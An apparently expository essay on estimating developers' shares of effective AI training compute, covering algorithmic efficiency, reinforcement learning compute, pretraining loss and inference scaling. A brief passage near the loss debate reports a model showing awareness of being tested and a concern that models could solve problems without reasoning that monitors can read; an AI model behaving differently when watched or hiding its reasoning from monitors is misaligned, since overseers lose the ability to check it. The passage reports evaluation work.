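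An analyst who multiplies DeepSeek's FLOP by two to credit it for 8-bit arithmetic is therefore double counting. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a similar case. Suppose a company buys more chips, and its utilization drops from 60% to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. Its engineers then bring utilization back to 60%. They may regard this as a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency, but the extra chips are already in the compute figure, and the company gets no more capability from each operation than before.

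If the mixture of experts reduced the compute DeepSeek needed by a factor of two or three, a factor of about four to six between DeepSeek's compute and Meta's remains to be explained. Better data could account for some of it, as could the examples that DeepSeek took from one of its reasoning models during post-training. Meta may also have been inefficient. It chose a conventional design for Llama 3.1 405B, with every parameter active, and used a lot of compute to make that design perform well.

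### What the published cost leaves out

DeepSeek-V3 became famous for costing $5.6 million. DeepSeek calculated this figure by multiplying the 2.788 million chip-hours of the whole training process by an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. According to its paper, the figure covers only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data.

The excluded work probably cost much more than the final run. At the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, final runs accounted for between 10% and 23% of R&D compute spending. If DeepSeek was similar, its R&D compute for this model cost roughly $25 million to $58 million. The $5.6 million also excludes the cost of staff and of training the model that supplied examples for post-training. These omissions don't affect the estimate of m, because Meta's figure also covers only a final run, but another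 company would have had to spend more than $5.6 million to develop DeepSeek-V3 from scratch.

### Measured rates of progress

Training methods improve every year, so a later model should need less compute than an earlier one to reach the same performance. To judge whether DeepSeek was unusually efficient, an analyst has to know how fast other developers were improving.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on standard tests of text prediction. They took a scaling law that relates loss to parameters and data, and added terms that let both become more effective each year. In simplified form,

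m = e^(r × (Y − Y₀))

where Y is the year, Y₀ is a reference year and r is the rate of progress that best fits the data. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which is a roughly threefold improvement per year, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months for the halving time. The estimate covers pretraining only and ends before reasoning models, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

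Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced text prediction with a single capability score, which they calculated from 179 models' results on 38 benchmarks. (Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses the same method.) They assumed that

S = k × ln(C) + b

where S is the capability score, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b represents the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three families of Llama models, in each of which Meta had trained models of different sizes in the same way. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. The range was enormous, from 1 to 50, mostly because the three families gave such different values of k. For the most efficient models of each period, the central estimate was about nine.

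The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt advanced AI development. The paper uses models from 2023 to 2025 and a simpler method. For each of several levels of benchmark performance, it tracks over time the least training compute any model had used to reach that level. That amount typically fell 16-fold a year by one way of averaging and nearly 60-fold by another.

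Inefficient models can inflate an estimate like this. Suppose the first developer to reach some score uses 10²⁶ FLOP when the best methods of the time would have needed only 10²⁵. If a more efficient developer reaches the same score a year later with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the lowest recorded compute for that score has fallen 40-fold, although the best methods have improved only fourfold. Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 are the most obvious candidates for such inefficient models. Leaving both out lowers the higher average from 57 to 44 and leaves the lower one at 16, so they are not the main reason the averages are high. But the data also omit efficient models whose developers have not disclosed their training compute. The results for individual levels of performance range from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year, so there is reason not to rely heavily on any average of them. Later developers may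 also have tuned their models to the benchmarks or trained them on the output of better models.

The last column of the table shows how much less compute a typical model should have needed if its developer trained it five months after Llama 3.1 405B:

| Estimate | What it tracks | Improvement per year | Over five months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | about 3× | 1.5× |
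| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Most capable models | about 6× | 2.1× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Most efficient models | about 9× | 2.5× |
| MIRI, 2025 | Least compute to reach a given score | 16–60× | 3.2–5.5× |

If Llama is a fair starting point, DeepSeek's 11.5-fold advantage over Meta put it well ahead of the trend on every estimate. Amodei argued in a January 2025 essay that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained nine to twelve months earlier, was a better comparison. He thought that costs were falling about fourfold a year, and that DeepSeek-V3 was weaker by enough to halve the compute it needed. On those assumptions, a cost eight times lower would have been normal. The "few tens of millions" of dollars that Anthropic spent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet is about four to nine times DeepSeek's $5.6 million, if "a few tens" means $20 million to $50 million.

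Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek, and the halving was a guess, but the two comparisons are compatible. DeepSeek was far more efficient than Meta and may have been about as efficient as American companies that did not publish their methods, so its m depends on which company it is compared with.

### Why efficiency is not a single number

In all of these estimates, the multiplier m is the same for a small training run as for a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption by training small models of several designs. These included transformers, which almost all current language models use, and LSTMs, the design that preceded them. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of performance, and 29 times as efficient at a better level that took more compute to reach.

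Most other improvements were small and didn't depend on scale. Combining the ones Gundlach and colleagues tested raised efficiency 7.9-fold over an LSTM at the smallest scale, less than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Extrapolating to 2023 levels of compute, they estimated a total gain since LSTMs of about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the switch to transformers and a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training data, two changes whose benefits grow with compute.

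Their largest models had only 29 million parameters, so they had to extrapolate a long way, and small errors in the fitted slopes would change the totals considerably. They also didn't test the effect of data, and their study stops in 2023. Still, the result offers an explanation for a discrepancy in the earlier work. Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain in about a decade, yet no model in their data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. Gains that large may be available only to developers training at frontier scale.

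The dependence of algorithmic efficiency on scale has a limited effect on compute shares, because the developers in the group mostly have similar compute budgets. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a mixture of experts improves efficiency 1.1-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP and fourfold at 10²⁵. If the benefit grows by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in compute, a developer with ten times its rival's compute gets about 1.3 times as much benefit from the method.

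The choice of reference method can matter more. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts models trained with more compute each year. The models' efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. With compute growing 4.1-fold a year, as they assume, the 63% figure means that m rises roughly as C^0.35. Suppose the four invented developers all use this method. Their effective shares equal their compute shares of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% if the reference is ordinary transformers, but become about 57%, 29%, 11% and 3% if it is LSTMs, even though no developer has better methods than the others. An analyst should therefore use a recent reference method, close to what the developers use, and say which one it is.

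### Estimating m from capability

Developers can measure m directly by training models of the same size with old and new methods. Outsiders usually have to infer it from test scores. Ho and colleagues report that the ten most capable models in their 2025 data were within about 0.2 points of each other. If two developers used equal compute and their models differed by 0.2 points, the developer of the better model would have an m of e^(0.2/0.168), or 3.3, relative to the other. The highest of the three values of k would give 2.7, and the lowest would give 5.3.

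This method has an awkward consequence. Writing b₀ for the quality of the reference method, the equation for capability can be rearranged to give

E = e^((S − b₀)/k)

The developer's actual training compute does not appear on the right-hand side. If the estimate of that compute is too high by a factor of four, the inferred m is too low by the same factor, and their product is unchanged. An analyst who estimates m this way is comparing capability scores expressed in FLOP. That may be the better comparison, but it gives up what made compute attractive, a count that is available early and easy to check.

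### Gains that everyone shares cancel out

Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate that extra compute accounted for slightly under two-thirds of the growth in effective compute in the decade before 2023. Kaplan says that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. If so, the balance has changed since that decade. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan also thinks that training compute is no longer a sufficient indicator of what a model can do.

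That conclusion is right for a single model and an amount of compute fixed years ago. It doesn't follow for a share. To see why, split each developer's efficiency into two parts, mᵢ = g × dᵢ, where g is the progress that all the developers have in common and dᵢ is whatever sets developer i apart. Its share of effective compute is

(g × dᵢ × Cᵢ) / (g × d₁ × C₁ + … + g × dₙ × Cₙ) = (dᵢ × Cᵢ) / (d₁ × C₁ + … + dₙ × Cₙ)

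The common factor g appears in every term, so it cancels. If every developer becomes six times as efficient in a year, no one's share changes. A plain compute share would still be accurate even if algorithmic progress accounted for nearly all the growth in capabilities, provided that the progress reached everyone at about the same time.

As algorithms improve, models of a given capability can fall below a fixed compute threshold. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP three years later, which is below both the European and Californian thresholds. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, it would take less than 5 × 10²³ FLOP. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) points out that a government relying on a threshold would have to keep lowering it, and that monitoring would become infeasible if a single consumer chip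 could eventually train a dangerous model. Nesov gives a smaller and more immediate example in the reply to backslashN. If Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the methods that became available in 2026 cut the compute needed by a factor of three (both numbers are guesses), an equally capable model now takes 10²⁶ FLOP.

Only the differences between developers distort a share. The size of the distortion follows from the same algebra. Let m̄ be the average efficiency of the group, weighted by compute share:

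m̄ = s₁ × m₁ + s₂ × m₂ + … + sₙ × mₙ

Developer i's adjusted share is sᵢ × mᵢ / m̄, where sᵢ is its unadjusted share of training compute, mᵢ is its algorithmic efficiency, and m̄ is the average efficiency. A developer twice as efficient as the average therefore has its share doubled.

### The four developers with unequal efficiency

In the base case, A, B, C and D were equally efficient. Now suppose that C and D have better methods, with m equal to 4 and 6, while A and B use the reference method. The weighted average is

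m̄ = 0.50 × 1 + 0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.05 × 6 = 1.7

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run (10²⁶ FLOP) | 5 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Compute share | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| Efficiency, m | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Effective compute (10²⁶ FLOP) | 5 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Share of effective compute | 29% | 18% | 35% | 18% |

After the adjustment, C ranks above A, and D equals B despite using a sixth of the compute. California's threshold would cover B's model, which used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but not D's equally capable model, which used 5 × 10²⁵. If all four developers doubled their efficiency, the last row of the table would not change.

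Factors of four and six are large but believable, given the gap between DeepSeek and Meta. The differences among the leading companies are probably smaller, because researchers publish, change jobs and copy what works. A developer that follows the same path as its rivals but t years behind has an efficiency of 1/gᵗ relative to theirs, where g is now the factor by which efficiency improves each year. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, being six months behind reduces a developer's relative efficiency by a factor of 2.4. If A were six months behind the other three in the base case, its share would fall from 50% to 29%. With threefold yearly improvement, it would fall only to 37%. The common rate of progress cancels out of the shares when no developer is behind, but it determines how much a given delay reduces a developer's share.

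The leader in efficiency can also change. According to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. These are trends in capability, not efficiency, so extra compute may explain part of them. But they suggest that an estimate of m for either company would be out of date within about a year.

### Whether efficient methods themselves take compute

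One argument for not adjusting compute is that if researchers find efficient methods by running experiments, a developer's R&D compute may already reflect its efficiency. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) builds this link into its forecasts. In its model, investment in compute leads to better algorithms, so slowing that investment also slows algorithmic progress.

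*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 and estimates how much compute went into the experiments in each original paper. The experiments behind the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the compute DeepSeek later used for the final training run of DeepSeek-V3. A quarter of the innovations needed negligible compute, in some cases because they were faster ways of doing mathematically identical work. Researchers limited to the training compute of GPT-2, or to a single machine with eight H100s, could have developed about half of the innovations.

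Excluding innovations that needed negligible compute, the compute used to develop a new innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. Frontier training runs grew faster, at about fourfold a year, so the typical innovation needed less and less compute relative to the models that used it. If the trend continued, the median innovation would need about 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028. Developer D, the smallest of the four hypothetical developers, could develop 50 such innovations with the compute from its one large run.

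Barnett says these figures understate the compute used for research. They cover published successes but not failed attempts, which may have used far more, and they mostly omit the later work of checking that a method still helps at full scale. They also exclude closed developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Gundlach and colleagues give a reason to think that the most valuable methods take the most compute to find, since a method whose benefit grows with compute may look unimpressive in a small experiment. Researchers corrected the balance between model size and data only after many large and costly training runs.

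So the reply is partly right about methods that developers discover themselves, but it fails for methods they borrow. Barnett found 17 innovations in DeepSeek-V3, only five of which DeepSeek had developed, and even that proportion may be too high because companies tend to cite their own work. Other organizations ran the experiments behind the remaining 12, so those experiments count toward their R&D compute or, for university research, toward no developer's total. Meta could have used most of the same published methods in Llama 3.1 405B and had far more chips than DeepSeek used, but it still got much less performance from each operation.

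R&D compute is therefore a better numerator than final-run compute for a developer that leads in research, but it can't replace an estimate of m. Analysts also shouldn't simply multiply R&D compute by m, because if a developer's own experiments raised its efficiency, the product counts both the compute those experiments used and the efficiency they gained. Multiplying final-run compute by m avoids this double counting and credits a borrowed method to the developer that used it, regardless of who discovered it.

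## Adjusting for reinforcement learning

A final training run now has two large parts, pretraining and reinforcement learning (RL). Until 2024, RL took so little compute that an analyst could ignore it. By mid-2025, at least one developer used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. An analyst who counts only pretraining now misses much of the compute and probably an even larger share of the capability.

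### How RL uses compute

The developer starts with a pretrained model and a large set of tasks, such as math problems with known answers or programming problems with tests. The model makes many attempts at each task. A program or a second model scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The updated model then makes the next batch of attempts, and the cycle repeats thousands of times.

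The method DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1 subtracts the average score for a task from the score of each attempt at it. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of 16 attempts are right. The average is 0.25, so before any rescaling each right attempt gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. If all 16 attempts are right or all are wrong, every attempt gets zero and the model learns nothing from them, although they took just as much compute to generate.

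Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, and learning from it takes about 6 more, as in pretraining. So, roughly,

C = N × (2G + 6U)

where N is the number of active parameters, G is the number of tokens the model generates and U is the number it learns from. If the developer uses every attempt, generation accounts for a quarter of the operations. If it discards three attempts in four, generation accounts for 57%.

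Generation takes a larger share of chip time, and therefore of cost, than of operations because it uses chips less efficiently. The chips must read the model's parameters from memory for every token the model generates, whereas during an update they can process all the tokens of an attempt at once. At an invented but plausible utilization of 5% for generation and 35% for updates, generation takes 70% of the chip time if the developer uses every attempt, and 90% if it discards three in four.

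To estimate the compute used in reinforcement learning, an outside analyst needs to know the number of tasks, the number of attempts at each task and the length of each attempt, but developers rarely publish any of these. With 100,000 tasks, 64 attempts at each and 20,000 tokens per attempt, a model with 50 billion active parameters would use about 5 × 10²² FLOP. If all three guesses were too low by a factor of three, the estimate would be too low by a factor of 27.

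Estimating compute from the number of chips and how long they run is not much better, because utilization varies widely. Denain and Wu give two ranges for utilization in RL, which together run from 1% to 20%. Chips can also sit idle while a model waits for its code to run or a web page to load.

It is also unclear what counts as RL compute. A 2025 post by Epoch AI and members of Google DeepMind's policy team lists work that the usual sum of pretraining and post-training leaves out. Building a reward model, which scores attempts when a simple check isn't enough, takes compute. OpenAI researchers partly credited such models for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, used other models to generate practice environments with tools, tasks and scoring rules.

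### From a few percent to rough parity

OpenAI's o1, released in late 2024, was the first widely known model to rely on large-scale RL for reasoning. Epoch AI's best guess is that this RL training took less than 10% of the compute OpenAI used to pretrain GPT-4o. OpenAI has not confirmed that o1 was built on GPT-4o.

DeepSeek gave a firmer figure for R1. Training it took 147,000 GPU-hours on H800 chips, or $294,000 at $2 an hour, not counting the cost of DeepSeek-V3, the pretrained model it started from. R1-Zero, an experimental version trained with RL alone, took 101,000 of those hours. Its score on AIME, a hard American mathematics contest for school students, rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 RL steps.

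Epoch AI estimates that R1-Zero's RL used a fifth as much compute as pretraining its base model, but DeepSeek's chip-hours suggest that this is far too high. Pretraining took 2.66 million chip-hours, and R1-Zero's RL took about 4% as many. To reach a fifth of the operations, each chip would have had to work five times as fast as in pretraining, at about 90% of its rated 8-bit speed. RL runs far below that speed, and the true fraction was probably below 4%. If a well-informed outside estimate can be five times too high for a developer as open as DeepSeek, estimates for closed developers deserve even less trust.

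In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that RL compute was growing roughly tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining. RL compute can grow at that rate, roughly 250-fold to 10,000-fold a year, only while it is a small part of the compute budget. If RL uses a tenth as much compute as pretraining, one more tenfold increase brings it level with pretraining. After that, RL compute can grow only about as fast as the developer's total chip supply, unless the developer cuts other uses of compute.

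When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it described the model's RL as being on the scale of pretraining. If xAI meant that the two used the same number of operations, RL accounts for half of Grok 4's training compute. If it meant that they used the same amount of chip time, and utilization was 14% for RL and 35% for pretraining, RL accounts for 29%.

The most useful public figure for 2026 is an upper limit from Anthropic, which said that most of its Claude models stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP, including RL. It is not publicly known how much of that total went to RL, although 机器之心 reports that Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments. Projecting the 2025 growth rate of RL compute forward would be a mistake, because it would soon put RL at a hundred times the compute of pretraining.

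### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI tried the alternative in February 2025 with GPT-4.5, a much bigger pretrained model that it presented as the next step in scaling up pretraining. The blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* describes the model as poorly received because its gains over GPT-4o were small and it did worse than o3-mini, a reasoning model about 50 times cheaper. OpenAI announced within two months that it would withdraw GPT-4.5.

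GPT-5 followed in August 2025 and was clearly more capable than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI concluded that it had probably taken less training compute, because OpenAI could gain more by adding RL to a smaller model than by pretraining another very large one. This is an inference, since OpenAI has not published either model's total. If it is right, an analyst who calculated shares from each company's newest flagship would have seen OpenAI's share fall just as its best model improved. Including RL in the total does not solve this problem, because Epoch AI's comparison already covers all of the training.

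### Loss and capability in the companies' own data

In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published figures that show how much pretraining loss leaves out. OpenAI's figures are log-perplexities, which Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, defines as the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token. A log-perplexity of 0.904 means that the model gave the correct token a geometric mean probability of about 40%, and 0.761 means about 47%.

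Kaplan set these losses, and Anthropic's own, beside scores on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's combined benchmark score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). 机器之心 reproduces the values:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
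| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

The two companies' losses are not comparable, because each company measured its models on its own data and in its own units. The scores are not quite comparable either, because Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public ones. Comparisons within a company are safer. From GPT-4o to o3, the loss hardly changed but the score rose by 22 points. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. The three Claude Sonnet models gained 10.5 points between June 2024 and February 2025 with no visible change in loss.

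RL does not explain all of the performance gains in models like o1 and o3, which also spend more compute on each answer. Epoch AI notes that heavier RL, longer reasoning and larger inference budgets all arrived within a few months of each other. But the models learned to use the extra reasoning through RL.

According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the loss of OpenAI's models changed little from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Except for GPT-4.5, nearly all of the company's progress in that period therefore came from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

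Part of that flatness could be an artefact of measurement. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer splits the same text into 10% fewer tokens, an equally good model's loss per token rises by 11%, which could hide real progress. OpenAI also concedes that its test set is small. Neither point explains much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3, which use the same tokenizer.

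Progress across the industry is loosely consistent with this account. Epoch AI found that the ECI's growth rate nearly doubled from April 2024, about when the leading companies turned to RL. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's later acceleration, which many others credit to AI agents helping with its research, may have been the same change happening later. Epoch AI found no acceleration on one benchmark, WeirdML V2, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Recent RL training has not concentrated on that setting. An operation used for RL may therefore add a lot of capability on some tasks and almost none on others.

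### The argument over loss as a common measure

Pachocki published OpenAI's losses to argue for using loss more. He thinks most of a model's intelligence comes from training it to predict a very large amount of data well, and that later methods mainly make use of that intelligence. He wants developers to adopt common limits on loss and other measurements, and to cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

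He has practical reasons for choosing loss. It sums up broad ability in one number, and models do not hit a ceiling on it as they do on ordinary benchmarks. It may give early warning of abilities nobody has tested for yet. Developers can also measure it before RL, which may carry risks of its own.

Older research supports part of this. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared pretrained models of different sizes, trained on different amounts of data. Models with the same loss performed about equally well on other tasks, so loss predicted performance better than size or compute did. None of those models had been trained with large-scale RL.

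Kaplan agrees that loss is a good forecasting tool inside a company but objects to using it as a limit. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he thinks loss sets a minimum for a model's capabilities but no maximum. A limit between 0.88 and 0.90 on OpenAI's scale would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3.

His second objection is that developers could make their loss look worse at almost no cost. For instance, they could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining or add a second training objective. The finished model would be just as good after RL, and customers don't pay for low loss. Compute is harder to game, at least if the analyst counts all of it. A count of pretraining compute alone can also be gamed, since the developer can move compute into RL.

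Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller models with very heavy RL, which could be more dangerous. Anthropic audited four models that went through the same post-training. Their scores for misaligned behavior, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, through 3.10 and 2.79 to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. Kaplan accepts that this is weak evidence, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested. OpenAI has the opposite worry, that stronger pretraining lets a model solve more problems without writing out reasoning that monitors could read. If Kaplan is right, an operation used for RL adds more risk than one used for pretraining, even when the two add equal capability, but if OpenAI is right, it may add less.

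Cotra and Denain found a sevenfold acceleration in OpenAI's loss, but neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a matching break. (The factor ranges from four to ten depending on how METR fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.) In a note on December 5, three METR researchers hypothesized that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Progress in that skill could raise benchmark scores while loss stays flat, as between GPT-4o and o3, and slower progress in it could offset the effect of a fall in loss.

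Loss could not replace compute in a share, because adding up developers' losses does not give a meaningful total from which to calculate percentages. The companies would also have to test their models on the same text to make the losses comparable. An analyst would then have to convert each loss into the compute that a reference method needs to reach it, which would produce a measure of effective compute that omits RL.

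### What an operation of RL buys

Adding RL to the total corrects the omission, but it treats an operation of RL as equal to an operation of pretraining. The evidence from 2024 and 2025 is strongly against that. In Epoch AI's comparison, o1 at its high setting scored 77% on a set of graduate-level science questions and 95% on hard mathematics problems, while GPT-4o scored 48% and 50%. Epoch AI thinks the scores would barely have changed if OpenAI had spent the same small amount of compute on more pretraining instead of RL.

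Kaplan's scores allow a rough comparison of RL with additional pretraining, using GPT-4o's pretraining compute as the unit. The RL used for o1 added 15.5 points. If it took a tenth of a unit, the most that Epoch AI thinks likely, that is 155 points per unit. GPT-4.5 gained 10 points over GPT-4o. If it took ten units, nine more than GPT-4o, that is about 1.1 points per additional unit. On these assumptions, o1's RL added about 140 times as many points per unit of compute as the additional pretraining.

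The return was much lower for o3. If its RL took ten times as much compute as o1's, the extra 0.9 units added 6.5 points, or about 7 per unit. This is a twentieth of o1's rate, though still six times the rate for GPT-4.5. The ten units and the tenfold increase are assumptions, and some of the gain came from longer reasoning when answering, so all these ratios could be wrong by a large factor. The drop from o1 to o3 is so large, however, that there would still be a drop even if the estimates were far off.

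Controlled experiments point the same way. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 chip-hours to study how success on a fixed set of problems rises with RL compute. They found an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

Here R₀ is the success rate before RL, A is the ceiling that the method approaches, M is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With B equal to 1, raising compute from a tenth of M to M takes the model from 9% of the possible gain to 50%. The next tenfold increase takes it to 91%, and the one after that only to 99%. A scaling law for pretraining has no such flat top within the range that developers have explored. (Harder problems would start a new curve, so the ceiling applies to a set of tasks, not to RL in general.)

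The ceiling also depends on the pretrained model. In the same experiments, a larger model overtook a smaller one while using about a sixth as much RL compute. Pretraining and RL therefore multiply each other's effect to some extent, so no fixed conversion rate between them can be exact.

An analyst can still use an approximate conversion rate between RL and pretraining compute. If Pᵢ is developer i's pretraining compute, Rᵢ is its RL compute, and w is the number of pretraining operations that would add as much capability as one RL operation, the adjusted total is Pᵢ + w × Rᵢ. Setting w to 0 counts pretraining alone, and setting it to 1 gives the plain sum. The o1 and o3 figures suggest that w is well above 1 for models that have had little RL and falls as they get more. A sensible developer keeps adding RL until one more operation adds about as much capability there as it would in pretraining.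 The value of w for the last RL operation should therefore move towards 1, while the average over all of the developer's RL stays higher.

### The four developers with RL

Suppose the base-case figures for A, B, C and D turn out to cover only pretraining. A and C each used a tenth as much compute for RL as for pretraining, while B and D each used equal amounts for both.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
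| Pretraining (10²⁶ FLOP) | 5 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| RL (10²⁶ FLOP) | 0.5 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| Share of pretraining | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| Share of the plain sum (w = 1) | 39% | 42% | 12% | 7% |
| Share with w = 10 for everyone | 19% | 64% | 6% | 11% |
| Share with w = 10 for A and C, 2 for B and D | 43% | 38% | 13% | 6% |

Counting RL puts B ahead of A, and applying a high w to every developer puts it far ahead. But B has done six times as much RL as A, so its returns have probably diminished more. If an average RL operation is worth two pretraining operations for B and ten for A, A leads again. The last row is arguably the most realistic, and it gives percentages closer to the plain sum's than w = 10 does. Without good evidence about w, the plain sum is the better default.

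When a developer's pretraining and RL compute are both known, an analyst should report them separately and give the share for at least two values of w. It helps to say whether the RL figure includes generation, discarded attempts and reward models, and whether it was originally given in operations or chip-hours. Converting chip-hours to operations requires a lower utilization rate for RL than for pretraining. If RL ran at 10% utilization, applying a pretraining rate of 35% makes the RL estimate 3.5 times the true value.

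When RL compute is unknown, it is more honest to report a range than to guess a figure or assume zero. If each of the four developers spent between 10% and 100% of its pretraining compute on RL, A's share of the plain sum is between 35% and 65%, and B's is between 19% and 44%. These ranges overlap, so either A or B could have the larger share, but both ranges are narrower than those that result from not knowing pretraining compute to within a factor of three. If RL compute could be as much as ten times pretraining compute, A's range widens to 9–91%, and it would be better to compare the developers' total R&D compute.

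## Adjusting for compute spent when models run

In *More compute, more capability*, the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated the length of hacking tasks that the best models could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the estimate was about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, it was about 14 hours. The extra tokens didn't add to training compute, so a count of training compute misses this difference, even if it includes RL.

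At 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, a model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 10¹⁹ FLOP on a task that takes 50 million tokens, which is a ten-millionth of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run. But a popular model's inference can use far more compute in total than its training, because the developer trains it once and people run it many times.

### Longer reasoning, more attempts and teams of agents

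The simplest way to use more inference compute is to let a model work longer. It can write out its reasoning, test an idea, notice a mistake and try something else. An agent, meaning a model that acts through tools such as a command line, eventually produces a record too long for it to read at once, but it can continue if its software replaces the older part with a summary.

Another way is to run many attempts and keep a good one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

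1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, 50 attempts give a 92% chance of at least one success. But something has to pick out the successful attempt. That is easy when the task is to write a program that can be tested, and hard when it is to give medical advice. Without a way to check, the usual fallback is to take the most common answer.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) shows how much the results of these two selection methods can differ. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy, half are hard, and each has two possible answers. On each attempt, the model has a 60% chance of getting an easy question right and a 20% chance of getting a hard one right (the percentages are illustrative). With one attempt per question, it scores 40% on average. As attempts increase, a perfect checker brings the score close to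 100%, but a majority vote brings it only to 50%, because the majority is nearly always wrong on the hard questions.

Several agents can also share a task and pass results to one another. The inference compute is then the team's total, so ten agents using 5 million tokens each count the same as one agent using 50 million. The gain is harder to predict than for separate attempts because it depends on how well the agents work together, which depends partly on their training.

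### A curve instead of a level

A model's capability varies with inference compute, so a test score is one point on a curve. METR (2026) writes the score as a function s(x), where x is the amount spent in money, tokens or time. Evaluators usually report the score at a fixed x, but they can instead report the x needed to reach a given score. METR's "expenditure horizon" is the largest budget at which the model does at least as well as a person with the same budget. On most tasks today, agents gain less from additional spending than people do, so people tend to do better once the budget is large enough.

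The ranking of two models can change with the number of tokens they are allowed to use. Suppose model X scores 40% with 1 million tokens and 45% with 10 million, while model Y scores 30% and 60%. X would rank first on a test with the smaller budget, but second on a test with the larger one.

### What evaluators found with larger budgets

The best evidence on dangerous abilities is for hacking. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports tests in which AISI and the security company Irregular gave models much larger token budgets than usual. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. For about 8% of the tasks, models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. To illustrate what this could mean for a safety decision, AISI describes a model that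 succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million, or about 5.4 points per doubling.

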